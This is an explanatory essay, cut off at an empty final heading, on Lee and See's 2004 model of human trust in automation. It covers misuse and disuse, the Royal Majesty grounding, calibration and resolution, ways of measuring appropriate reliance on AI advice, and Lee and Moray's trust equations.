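# Lee and See's account of trust in automation, and whether concrete details about a system increase trust

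## The problem of relying on imperfect automation

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines that suit them. Automation means technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, such as an autopilot or a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray. Some automation acts on its own, while a decision aid gives a recommendation or an estimate and leaves the final decision to a person. No automation is right every time, so its users must judge when to rely on it and when to overrule it. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review article in the journal *Human Factors*, describes how they do this, and later research on trust in AI builds on it.

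### Misuse and disuse

Lee and See begin with accidents. They write that the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. They give no date or place for the crash and cite a 1995 trade article, Aviation Week's *Airbus Seeks to Keep Pilot, New Technology in Harmony*. Their two-line account illustrates the problem but is too short to establish what the pilots were thinking.

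Far more is known about the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose voyage the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995. About 52 minutes later, the antenna cable of its satellite navigation (GPS) receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading alone, and the autopilot kept steering by those estimates without correcting for wind or current. The only signs were a one-second series of chirps and two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, away from the console where the officer on watch normally sat. Wind and sea pushed the ship westward, and on the evening of June 10 it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles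 from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Lee and See say the ship drifted for 24 hours, but the NTSB's figure is more than 34 hours, nearly the whole voyage up to the grounding.

The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took the coordinates from the faulty GPS receiver, so the plots could not reveal its error. An independent radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately checked the GPS against it. The chief officer saw an echo on the radar where he expected a buoy and did not confirm it by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When the lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, the second officer took no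 action.

The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge system first in its finding on the probable cause. It also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the equipment, the operating procedures and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told, so trust is only part of the explanation. But the equipment had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have stopped seeing any need to check a second source.

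In Lee and See's third case, by contrast, some operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost part of the benefit. The case comes from field studies that the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff published in 1988. Lee and See quote an operator from her book who used to know how a boiler was running from its sounds and smells and the color of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable away from them. A review of the book, *I wouldn't bank on IT*, recounts what Zuboff called a "crisis of trust" at the pulp mills, where workers did not know what the symbols on their screens meant or what pressing a button really did. An engineer explained that anyone who saw a dash on the screen had to picture a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp.

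Lee and See take their terms for these two kinds of failure from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on the use and misuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation where its critical assumptions do not hold, as on the Royal Majesty. Disuse is rejecting automation that could have done the job, as in the mills. With a decision aid, the corresponding errors are overreliance (following the aid when it is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting it when it is right).

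*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that people often under-use automated aids and also rely on them too much. So maximizing trust is the wrong goal, because a change that makes everyone trust a system more will help the mill operator but harm the ship's officer. Lee and See therefore advise designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

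### The 2004 review and what came before it

Almost thirty years earlier, in 1975, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise automatic systems, suggested that trust might govern relations between people and automation as it does relations between people. Bonnie Muir developed the idea in a 1987 paper on decision aids. According to Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), Muir's account begins with an accurate mental model, which lets the operator understand the system and predict what it will do.

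Muir and Neville Moray, and then Lee and Moray, had volunteers run simulated industrial plants, where they could work a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and asked them how much they trusted the equipment. People generally used the automation they trusted and rejected the rest. Researchers call this kind of simulation a microworld. It keeps the essential elements of a real system but leaves out the complications that would make a controlled experiment impossible. Most of the early evidence on trust in automation comes from microworlds, though field studies of autopilots, ship navigation and process plants had similar results.

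By the early 2000s, many findings had accumulated, and some seemed to contradict one another. John D. Lee, then an associate professor of industrial engineering at the University of Iowa, and Katrina A. See, who had studied trust in automation there for a master's degree, set out to reconcile them. Their paper is a review, with no new experiment. It uses research on how trust works in organizations, personal relationships and the brain to build a conceptual model, and derives design advice that Lee and See call tentative. Each claim is only as strong as the studies behind it, and many of those studies concern trust between people or trust in websites.

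Researchers who study AI have built on Lee and See's 2004 model. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) analyzed 1,156 empirical articles published from 2000 onward. They count Lee and See's paper among the earlier research on trust in technology that this work grew out of, and cite it for the point that trust can lead to reliance but doesn't have to. They criticize the field because most of its research is still exploratory and it lacks theories fitted to particular contexts. They also distinguish AI from traditional automation because AI systems learn, which the controllers in the early experiments did not. It is reasonable to apply the 2004 model to AI decision aids, but doing so requires separate evidence.

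### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another human, provided it acts on the person's behalf. Vulnerability is part of the definition because trust only becomes an issue when somebody depends on the agent. For example, a passenger who watches the autopilot's display out of curiosity while the pilot flies by hand does not depend on the autopilot.

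Earlier researchers had used "trust" in incompatible ways. The psychologist Julian Rotter treated it as an expectation that one can rely on another's word. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Their 1995 definition was the most widely accepted when Lee and See wrote. Others, such as Morton Deutsch, used the term for the state of being at risk that results from acting.

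Lee and See borrow a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Information and experience shape a person's beliefs, which lead to an attitude, a judgment influenced by feeling. The attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain and reliance is the behavior. An officer on the Royal Majesty, for example, might have believed that the GPS had been accurate for years and so trusted it to keep the ship on course. He might then have decided to navigate by it that night, and done so by plotting its coordinates without using the Loran-C.

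Some philosophers object that people can only rely on machines, not trust them. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) set out this argument in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*. On this view, trust means accepting vulnerability, and an object cannot betray anyone because it has no understanding of that vulnerability. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, but answer that it embodies those of its designers and that people tend to attribute motives to machines anyway, especially to machines that talk. Their definition of trust also requires only an expectation of help, not a belief in the machine's good will, which is enough for studying what people do with decision aids.

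### Why trust and reliance come apart

Trust is not the only thing that determines whether an operator relies on automation, so measuring either trust or reliance is not enough to infer the other. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. An operator may also trust a system but not use it because setting it up would take more effort than it saves.

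People also rely on automation they trust little or not at all, which Benk and colleagues call "reliance without trust." Someone who doubts an automatic controller may leave it running because they are too busy with other tasks to take over. Lee and See note that people will even rely on faulty equipment if they know about the fault beforehand.

Users' confidence in themselves also affects whether they rely on automation. In Lee and Moray's experiments, operators tended to choose manual control when they had high self-confidence and low trust in the automatic controller, and to use the controller when the reverse was true. This self-confidence can be misplaced. In a 1993 study by Yili Liu and two colleagues, people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system, even though the system was modeled on their behavior and performed exactly as well as they did. Users who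 overrate themselves in this way may reject a good aid even if they don't think badly of it.

### Ratings and observed choices

Researchers accordingly have two ways of measuring, and they capture different things. A rating scale captures the attitude. Participants say how far they agree with a series of statements about the system, and the researcher averages the answers into a score; one common scale, published by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues in 2000, has twelve items. Observed choices capture the behavior. Where the task is a yes-or-no decision, the researcher can count how often people follow the recommendation. Where the task is an estimate, a usual measure is the weight of advice. Participants give a first estimate, see the system's advice and then give a final estimate:

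weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person values a house at $200,000, the aid estimates $300,000, and the person settles on $250,000. The weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

Confusing trust with reliance can make compatible findings seem contradictory. Scharowski and colleagues give two examples from research on explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones with the help of a machine's predictions. Highlighting the relevant words and showing similar examples improved performance and raised "trust," by which Lai and Tan meant the share of predictions that people followed. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm made university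 admission decisions. Understanding improved, but trust, which they measured with a questionnaire, did not change. The first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust, on different tasks, so the results do not conflict. Scharowski and colleagues suspect that this confusion explains some of the mixed evidence on whether transparency raises trust. Their position paper does not test this, but trust and reliance did differ in a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, whose participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

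Neither trust nor reliance, measured alone, shows whether people are right to trust a system. Researchers have to either compare trust with what the system can do, a match that Lee and See call calibration, or count reliance separately for the cases where the system is right and where it is wrong. In a made-up example, an aid for yes-or-no decisions is right in 80 cases out of 100. People follow it in 65 of those 80 cases and in 5 of the 20 where it is wrong, so they follow it 70 times and reach the correct answer 80 times. The designers then add information to the screen, and people follow the aid 85 times. This increase in reliance raises the number of correct answers to 95 if the aid is right in all 15 extra cases, but lowers it to 65 if the aid is wrong in all of them.

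The officers of the Royal Majesty had a screen that showed a detailed map with the ship's position and planned track, which the NTSB called a "very salient and seemingly accurate picture." The map looked just as convincing after the antenna cable came loose, and the officers, in the NTSB's words, were "sailing the map display." But the mill workers who could not connect a dash on a screen with a room full of pulp plainly needed something more concrete, and the suppliers hoped to give them better graphics. Lee and See observe, in a passage on display design, that concrete details tend to increase trust. Do such details really raise people's trust in a system, and does the system deserve the added trust?

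## What trust rests on and when it is appropriate

The officers of the Royal Majesty could judge their receiver by its years of good service, while the mill workers did not clearly understand how their controls worked. Lee and See classify the information that people can base trust on, and then define when trust in a system is appropriate.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information about automation: what it does (performance), how it operates (process) and why its designers developed it (purpose). A decision aid might, for example, examine X-rays of injured wrists and advise emergency doctors whether a bone is broken.

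Performance covers the aid's present and past operation, including its reliability, predictability and ability. A doctor gets performance information by learning that the aid found 92 of the last 100 fractures, or by seeing it miss two this week. Performance is specific to a goal and situation, so a good record on wrists is weak evidence about ankles.

Process concerns whether the aid's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the user's goals. The doctor might learn that the aid looks for breaks in the outline of the bone. Lee and See expect people to trust automation if its algorithms are understandable and seem able to do the job. The doctor then trusts how the aid works as well as its next result.

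Purpose concerns whether people are using the aid as its designers intended. If the designers built it for adults, a doctor who uses it on a child goes beyond its purpose. The difference matters because children's bones have growth plates, strips of cartilage that look like gaps on an X-ray. The doctor can take this into account only if somebody has explained what the designers intended.

These three kinds of information correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman named in 1995 as the grounds for trusting another person. Ability means competence in some domain, integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts, and benevolence means good intentions toward that person. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, explain that in the 1995 model trust is high when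 a person sees all three as high, and a shortfall in any of them can weaken it. Ability applies easily to machines, but a wrist aid has no principles or good intentions, so Lee and See replace integrity with the soundness of the aid's procedure and benevolence with the intent of its designers.

Lee and See support their scheme with a table that sorts the terms from 14 earlier studies, nearly all about trust between people, into performance, process and purpose. The fit is rough in places. Five of the studies have no entry under process, and one row lists predictability under process, although the text lists it as part of performance. Still, there is some evidence that users distinguish the three. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant and rate their trust in it on three scales. Changes in how well the plant performed explained more of the variation in the performance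 ratings than in the other two, while the presence of a fault had its largest effect on the process ratings.

### Inferring one from another

Users seldom have all three kinds of information, so they infer what is missing. A doctor who repeatedly sees the aid miss hairline cracks may conclude that it examines only the rough outline of the bone (from performance to process). If the aid stays silent unless it is almost certain, the doctor may suppose that the designers mainly wanted to avoid false alarms (from process to purpose). Users can also reason from purpose to process to performance. A doctor who knows that the designers had adults in mind can infer that the aid learned from adult X-rays, and predict that it will mistake growth plates for fractures without ever having seen it do so. The officers of the Royal Majesty could not learn from their receiver's good record what it would do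 without its antenna, because that required knowing how it worked.

Lee and See argue that designs that make such inferences easier should lead to more appropriate trust. They also expect trust to suffer when the inferences conflict with what the user observes, as when an aid with a seemingly sound method keeps making mistakes. The kinds of information may also conflict with each other, as when the hospital says the aid is meant to catch every fracture but the doctors find that its settings suppress all but the obvious ones. Trust between people is especially damaged by a gap between a manager's stated intentions and conduct, according to a 1978 study of managers that Lee and See cite.

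Trust with several bases is also sturdier than trust with only one. A doctor who trusts the wrist aid only because of its record may lose that trust after a bad week. Another doctor, who also knows how the aid works and what it is for, may trace the mistakes to a batch of blurred images and go on trusting it with sharp ones. Lee and See use this idea to explain why trust in automation looks robust in some studies and fragile in others. However, their evidence comes from research on trust between people, including a 1985 study which found that trust in a partner's motives is less fragile than trust in the partner's reliability. Sturdier trust is also harder to correct if it was too high to begin with.

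### Which part of the system people trust

A second dimension, the level of detail, describes which part of the system the trust concerns, from the whole system through its functions and subfunctions down to a single mode. It does not refer to how much information a screen shows or how vivid that information is. One short sentence about a single mode is therefore at a finer level of detail than a long manual about the system in general.

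Each kind of information can come at different levels of detail. Suppose the wrist aid has two functions, finding fractures and measuring the angle of a displaced bone. A doctor can have performance information about the whole aid ("it is usually right") or about one function ("its angles are off by ten degrees on average"). Information about process and purpose can also cover the whole aid or one function.

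Research on people suggests that trust at one level is a poor predictor of trust at another. Lee and See report that people's general trust does not seem to be reliably related to their trust in specific individuals. Employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organization depends on whether they feel it supports them and treats them justly. By analogy, doctors who trust the hospital's software in general may still distrust the angle measurements. Designers who want users to treat the parts of a system differently may therefore need to give them information about each part.

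### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability with three terms, and Baltes and colleagues observe that later authors mostly cite the 2004 review for these terms. Two of them appear in a graph with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis, the person's trust on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where trust matches capability. Calibration is how close a person's trust is to this line. Points above the line represent overtrust, which leads to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which leads to disuse.

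Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The graph shows poor resolution as a wide range of capability that corresponds to a narrow range of trust. With good resolution, the two ranges are equally wide.

A person can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. Suppose the wrist aid is right on 95 percent of sharp images and 65 percent of blurred ones, and half the images are blurred, so it is right 80 percent of the time overall. A doctor who expects 80 percent accuracy on both kinds of image has the average right, but trusts the aid too much on blurred images and too little on sharp ones. Another doctor expects 85 percent on sharp images and 75 percent on blurred ones. This doctor correctly trusts the aid more on sharp images, but the expected gap is only 10 points, while the actual gap is 30.

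Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, the doctor trusts the aid to find fractures without also trusting the angles it gives. In experiments with simulated industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it, which shows that people can make such distinctions. How finely they do so depends on their goals and the information available to them.

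With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment and from situation to situation. A doctor might trust the aid less tonight because the regular X-ray machine is out of order and the portable one takes blurred pictures. With low temporal specificity, trust reflects only the aid's long-run record. Lee and See cite a study in which training made air traffic controllers' trust more appropriate when the reliability of their decision aids depended on the situation.

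The graph is hard to use in practice because trust and capability have no common unit. Nobody can say whether a rating of 5 on a seven-point trust scale lies above or below the diagonal for an aid that is right 80 percent of the time. Researchers can ask users to estimate the aid's accuracy instead, but that measures a belief about the aid, not the attitude of trust.

Calibration also leaves out people's reasons for trusting. Baltes and colleagues cite philosophers' distinction between well-grounded trust, which matches the facts, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Someone who arrives at the right level of trust by luck has well-grounded but unjustified trust. Someone who relies on performance reports without knowing that they are forged has justified trust that doesn't match the facts. Concrete details such as a photograph or a tidy layout might bring a person's trust to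 the right level without giving them any evidence about the system, which leaves them no way to adjust when the system gets worse.

### Trustworthy and trustable automation

The graph also illustrates Lee and See's rule that designers should aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. Details on a screen do not change how often the aid is right, so if they increase trust, they move the user straight up the graph, either toward the diagonal, where trust matches the aid's capability, or away from it.

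Most of their other recommendations follow from the three kinds of information. They advise designers to show the automation's past performance and how it depends on the situation, reveal intermediate results in a form operators can follow, simplify the algorithms, and explain the automation's purpose and range of use in terms of the user's goals. Each of these could raise or lower trust. For example, a screen showing that a system has performed poorly on blurred images ought to make doctors more cautious about relying on it for those images.

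Lee and See also distinguish trustable automation from trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably. Trustable automation helps people trust it with good calibration, high resolution and high specificity, so they can adapt their reliance to what it can do. Lee and See consider trustability important because design errors, poor maintenance and unforeseen conditions make perfect reliability impossible.

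The two qualities can conflict, since the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are extremely hard to understand. Suppose a complex wrist aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, and doctors can see no pattern in its mistakes. They follow it every time and make 90 correct decisions. A simpler aid is right in only 85 cases, but all its mistakes are on blurred images. The doctors learn to check those images themselves, catch 10 of the 15 mistakes without rejecting any good advice, and make 95 correct decisions. Lee and See suggest that the simpler system may be preferable in some circumstances, but leave open how often, and how far training or a better display could remove the conflict.

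Whether users should judge an aid's advice case by case depends on the kind of errors it makes. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people may learn to recognize, from random errors, which have no identifiable pattern. If all of an aid's errors are random and it performs better on average than its user, the user does best to follow it every time. Extra information about single cases then cannot improve the user's decisions and may make them worse. If the errors are systematic, users can gain by judging case by case.

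### Counting the two kinds of error

Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Mehrotra and colleagues also find that researchers disagree on what appropriate trust means and often confuse it with appropriate reliance. Many current studies avoid the problem of units by counting what people do when the aid is right and when it is wrong.

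In another version of the made-up example, a user works through the same 100 yes-or-no decisions twice with an aid that is right in 80 of them. The aid has a sparse display in the first round and a detailed one in the second, and the user starts the second round with no memory of the first.

| | Sparse display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 68 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
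| Wrong recommendations followed | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All recommendations followed | 76 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Underreliance (right recommendations rejected) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Overreliance (wrong recommendations followed) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Correct decisions | 68 + 12 = 80 | 74 + 6 = 80 |

The detailed display halved underreliance but raised overreliance from 40 to 70 percent. A researcher who measured only how often the user followed the aid would call the display a success, and one who measured only correct decisions would find that it made no difference. Both would miss that the user had become much worse at telling good advice from bad. With the sparse display, the user followed right recommendations 45 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 22.5 points with the detailed display.

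Companies can easily count how many recommendations people follow, which makes this number a tempting measure of trust. Baltes and colleagues criticize research on AI coding assistants, some of it by employees of companies that sell the assistants, for equating trust with a high rate of accepted suggestions. In the example, that rate rises by 12 points while the user makes as many mistakes as before.

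The tie at 80 correct decisions also depends on how often the aid is right. For a yes-or-no task,

correct decisions = right recommendations followed + wrong recommendations overridden

Suppose the user keeps following the same shares of right and wrong recommendations. If the aid improves to 90 right answers in 100, the user makes about 86 correct decisions with the detailed display and 82.5 with the sparse one. If the aid is right only half the time, the user makes about 61 correct decisions with the detailed display and 72.5 with the sparse one. The aid's accuracy can therefore change which display does better in an experiment, and researchers often show participants more errors than the aid would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues used an aid that was 86 percent accurate but gave each participant eight right and eight wrong recommendations. This provides enough errors to study, but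 a gain or loss in overall accuracy under such conditions may not hold in ordinary use.

### Taking the user's first answer into account

The counts in the table also don't show whether a user who followed a wrong recommendation was led away from the right answer or would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues consider this difference important, especially ethically, so they collect a first and a final answer, as researchers do to calculate the weight of advice.

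A yes-or-no case then has eight possible outcomes, since the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the advice merely confirms the first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or on themselves. They calculate two ratios from the rest:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

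relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would take all the good advice they needed and resist all the bad advice that could have misled them. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal, partly because no one can detect random errors.

To apply the ratios to the example, suppose that the user's first answers are right in 60 of the 80 cases where the aid is right and in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong, and that the user always keeps an answer that matches the aid's. With the sparse display, the user corrects 8 of 20 wrong answers and keeps 12 of 14 right ones, for a relative AI reliance of 0.40 and a relative self-reliance of 0.86. With the detailed display, these ratios are 0.70 and 0.43. Six of the aid's wrong recommendations matched mistakes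 the user had already made, so the aid misled the user in two cases with the sparse display and eight with the detailed one.

Real experiments have produced similar shifts. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than those that only pointed out features, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Schemmer and colleagues, by contrast, found that highlighting influential words raised relative AI reliance without significantly reducing self-reliance.

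Schemmer and colleagues also propose that reliance is appropriate only if the person and the aid together do better than either would alone. Neither display meets this threshold, because the user gets 74 answers right alone and 80 with the aid, and the aid alone also gets 80. The threshold is strict enough to exclude some sensible reliance. Wang and colleagues argued in 2008 that if an aid is right 99 percent of the time and its user 50 percent, following it every time is sensible. The pair would then do no better than the aid alone, so the reliance would not count as appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues, however, have in mind situations where many of the errors are systematic and a person can add something.

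### The state of measurement in 2026

Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI by what people did. Ten compared final decisions with right and wrong advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two assessed whether the aid's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, reported in 16 studies. Thirteen studies reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, so harm from rejecting good advice is more likely to go unnoticed than harm from following bad advice.

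Studies calculate overreliance in different ways. In the table above, it is the share of wrong recommendations that the user follows, which is 40 percent with the sparse display and 70 percent with the detailed one. Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of right first answers that people change to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. By that formula, the same user's overreliance is 2 out of 34 with the sparse display and 8 out of 34 with the detailed one, or about 6 and 24 percent. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that other studies combine the results for good and bad advice into a sum or a ratio. Such a score can improve even when people are no better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, explanations raised overall appropriate reliance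 by a few points, but the separate counts gave no evidence that people could better tell right advice from wrong.

The experiments also share features that limit what we can learn from them about people at work. Twenty of the 22 used participants without special expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Twenty asked participants for their own answer before showing them the advice, which made them think about the case first, as a busy doctor might not. Most of the tasks had a fixed right answer, so the measures are hard to apply to a chatbot's long reply, which may be partly right and partly wrong. Most of the studies also treated reliance as fixed, although a person may rely on an aid quite differently after using it for a while.

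## How trust forms and changes with use

A doctor may rely on the wrist aid quite differently after a year than in the first week, even if the aid stays the same. Lee and See explain such changes by describing first how people turn information about a system into trust, and then how using the system, or leaving it off, determines what people learn about it next.

### Reasoning, categories and feeling

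In the analytic process, people reason from evidence. The doctor might count the fractures that the aid has missed, estimate the chance of another miss and weigh the harm it could do against the time the aid saves. Some scholars of business and organizations treat trust mainly as such a calculation. Lee and See think the calculation is a useful standard for how much people should trust but a poor description of how trust arises, since even experts seldom calculate consciously or compare every alternative.

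The analogical process takes less effort. People trust a person or machine according to the category they place it in. They trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title, and a doctor may trust a new aid because the hospital approved it. This process also draws on reputation and gossip. In a 1995 experiment, false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted the effect. Trust based on categories and rules is fragile if circumstances change. In a 2002 study, people whose roles had depended on binding contracts trusted each other much less once the contracts were gone.

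The affective process works through feeling. Lee and See write that "people not only think about trust, they also feel it." A doctor who sees the aid miss an obvious fracture may feel uneasy before working out what went wrong, and that unease draws attention to the aid. Feelings can also guide people when no rule fits and they have no time to calculate.

Lee and See regard trust as ultimately an emotional response, so they hold that feeling influences it most, though reasoning and categories also contribute. They also hold that feeling affects reasoning more than the reverse, because it influences which information people select and how they interpret it. If they are right, a display can change a user's trust in a system without giving the user any new reason to trust or distrust it.

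### The gambling task

Lee and See argue that feeling matters even when people have time to think. Their main evidence comes from the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues, who studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. The patients could still reason and remember, but their emotions and decisions were badly impaired.

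In the gambling task, players repeatedly draw cards from several decks, some of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. The patients chose the immediate gains and did much worse than healthy players. In 1997 the researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly. Healthy players reacted strongly to a large loss, while the patients did not. Healthy players also began to react ahead of risky choices, and to avoid them, before they consciously recognized the risk.

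The card experiments are only indirect evidence about automation. A deck of cards does not act on anyone's behalf, so the task does not involve trust as Lee and See define it. They list it among laboratory tasks with "no direct connection to real systems." The experiments support the view that people need feelings to choose well under uncertainty, but the claim that feeling dominates trust in machines is a further inference.

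A 2002 brain-imaging study by James Rilling and colleagues comes closer. Volunteers played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Cooperating with another person activated two brain regions, a pattern that may reflect trust and goodwill, while cooperating with a computer activated only one of them, the orbitofrontal cortex. People's reactions to a cooperative machine and to a cooperative person therefore seem to overlap only partly.

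### Trusting something that has no intentions

People trust each other mainly because of loyalty, benevolence and shared values. These require intentions, so findings about human trust may not apply to machines. Lee and See reply that automation embodies its designers' intentions. This reply works well for a wrist aid whose designers told the doctors what they built it for. It works less well if the designers' interests differ from the doctors', or if the aid has learned something from its training images that no designer intended.

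In a 2000 experiment, Stephan Lewandowsky and two colleagues compared trust in a machine with trust in a person. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to someone they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust developed similarly in both cases and dropped quickly when performance declined. But participants' trust was more closely related to their decision to hand over the pump when they thought a machine would run it. When they thought a person would, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to others. Findings about how trust between people responds to performance therefore apply to machines better than findings about how people manage their standing with each other.

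### The feedback loop

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. Suppose an operator can run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

1. The operator gets information about the controller from the display, a manual or a colleague.
2. This leads to a belief, such as that the controller keeps the flow steady.
3. The belief and the feelings it arouses produce a level of trust, which also depends on how inclined the operator is to trust in general.
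4. The operator forms an intention by weighing this trust against other things, including self-confidence, workload, risk and the effort of switching the controller on.
5. The operator then relies on the controller, unless lack of time or a mistake in setting it up prevents this.
6. The controller does well or badly, partly because of outside conditions such as maintenance, and the operator observes the result. This is new information, and the loop starts again.

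The loop can keep trust too low. An operator who distrusts the controller leaves it off, and so has no chance to see it work well. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's experiments after the automation became more reliable.

The problem should be milder with decision aids. An operator can see how well a controller works only while it runs the pump, but a doctor can compare the wrist aid's advice with the specialist's later report even after rejecting the advice. A doctor who distrusts the aid can therefore come to trust it, provided the doctor leaves it on and keeps looking at its advice.

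The loop can also keep trust too high. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted automation, the less they monitored it. People who seldom check a system miss some of its faults, so their trust may keep growing, as it probably did on the Royal Majesty. A little manual work can help break this pattern. In a 1996 flight simulation, participants who took over engine monitoring for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting later automation failures.

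### The pasteurization plant experiments

In a 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray measured how quickly trust responds to what people observe. Participants with no previous experience ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, report that each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. Each trial took about six minutes. During a fault, what the plant delivered differed from what the operator had set by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35 percent. Some faults were temporary and others lasted.

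The effect of a fault spread over several trials. Lee and Moray described this with an equation, which appears in Raeth and Reising (1998), *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed:

trust now = 0.570 × trust last trial − 0.740 × fault now + 0.740 × 0.400 × fault last trial + 0.062 × performance now − 0.062 × 0.210 × performance last trial

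Performance runs from 0 to 100, and the four fault sizes are coded from 1 to 4. The full equation also has a term for random variation. The first number, 0.570, represents inertia because it carries more than half of the previous trust rating into the next one. Lee and Moray found that adding data from two or three trials back did not improve the fit, so older experience affected trust only through its effect on the previous rating.

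For example, suppose performance stays at 80 throughout and trust has settled at 9.1. A 30 percent fault, which counts as 3, lowers trust to 6.9. If the fault is gone by the next trial, trust rises to 8.7, then 8.9, then 9.0. If the fault persists, trust falls to 6.5, then 6.3, and eventually levels off at about 6.0.

This equation predicts trust, not reliance. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation with four experiments on the plant, also modeled how much operators used its three automatic controllers. Lee and Moray published the equation for reliance in 1994:

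automatic control now = a × automatic control last trial + b × (trust − self-confidence) + c × individual bias + random variation

Here a, b and c are weights, and individual bias is a person's general readiness to use automation. The model explained between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in how much operators used the controllers.

These figures, which Lee and See give as 60 and 86 percent, are for a model that includes self-confidence, individual bias and what the operator did on the last trial, as well as trust. Lee and See report them directly after describing how trust changes over time, so a reader could easily credit them to trust alone. People tend to continue what they are doing, so an equation that includes their previous choice will often fit well, and the percentages do not measure how much trust adds. Still, the model also described operators' behavior in Lee's third experiment,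 which used different faults, and the individual biases corresponded to people's general attitudes toward automation.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues criticize the trust equation because it treats trust as a simple sum of these terms without explaining why, and works only where someone can quantify faults and performance. Raeth and Reising ran into the second problem when they adapted the equation to fighter pilots. They had to make up a value for complete failure because the experiments had not tested faults above 35 percent.

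### Inertia

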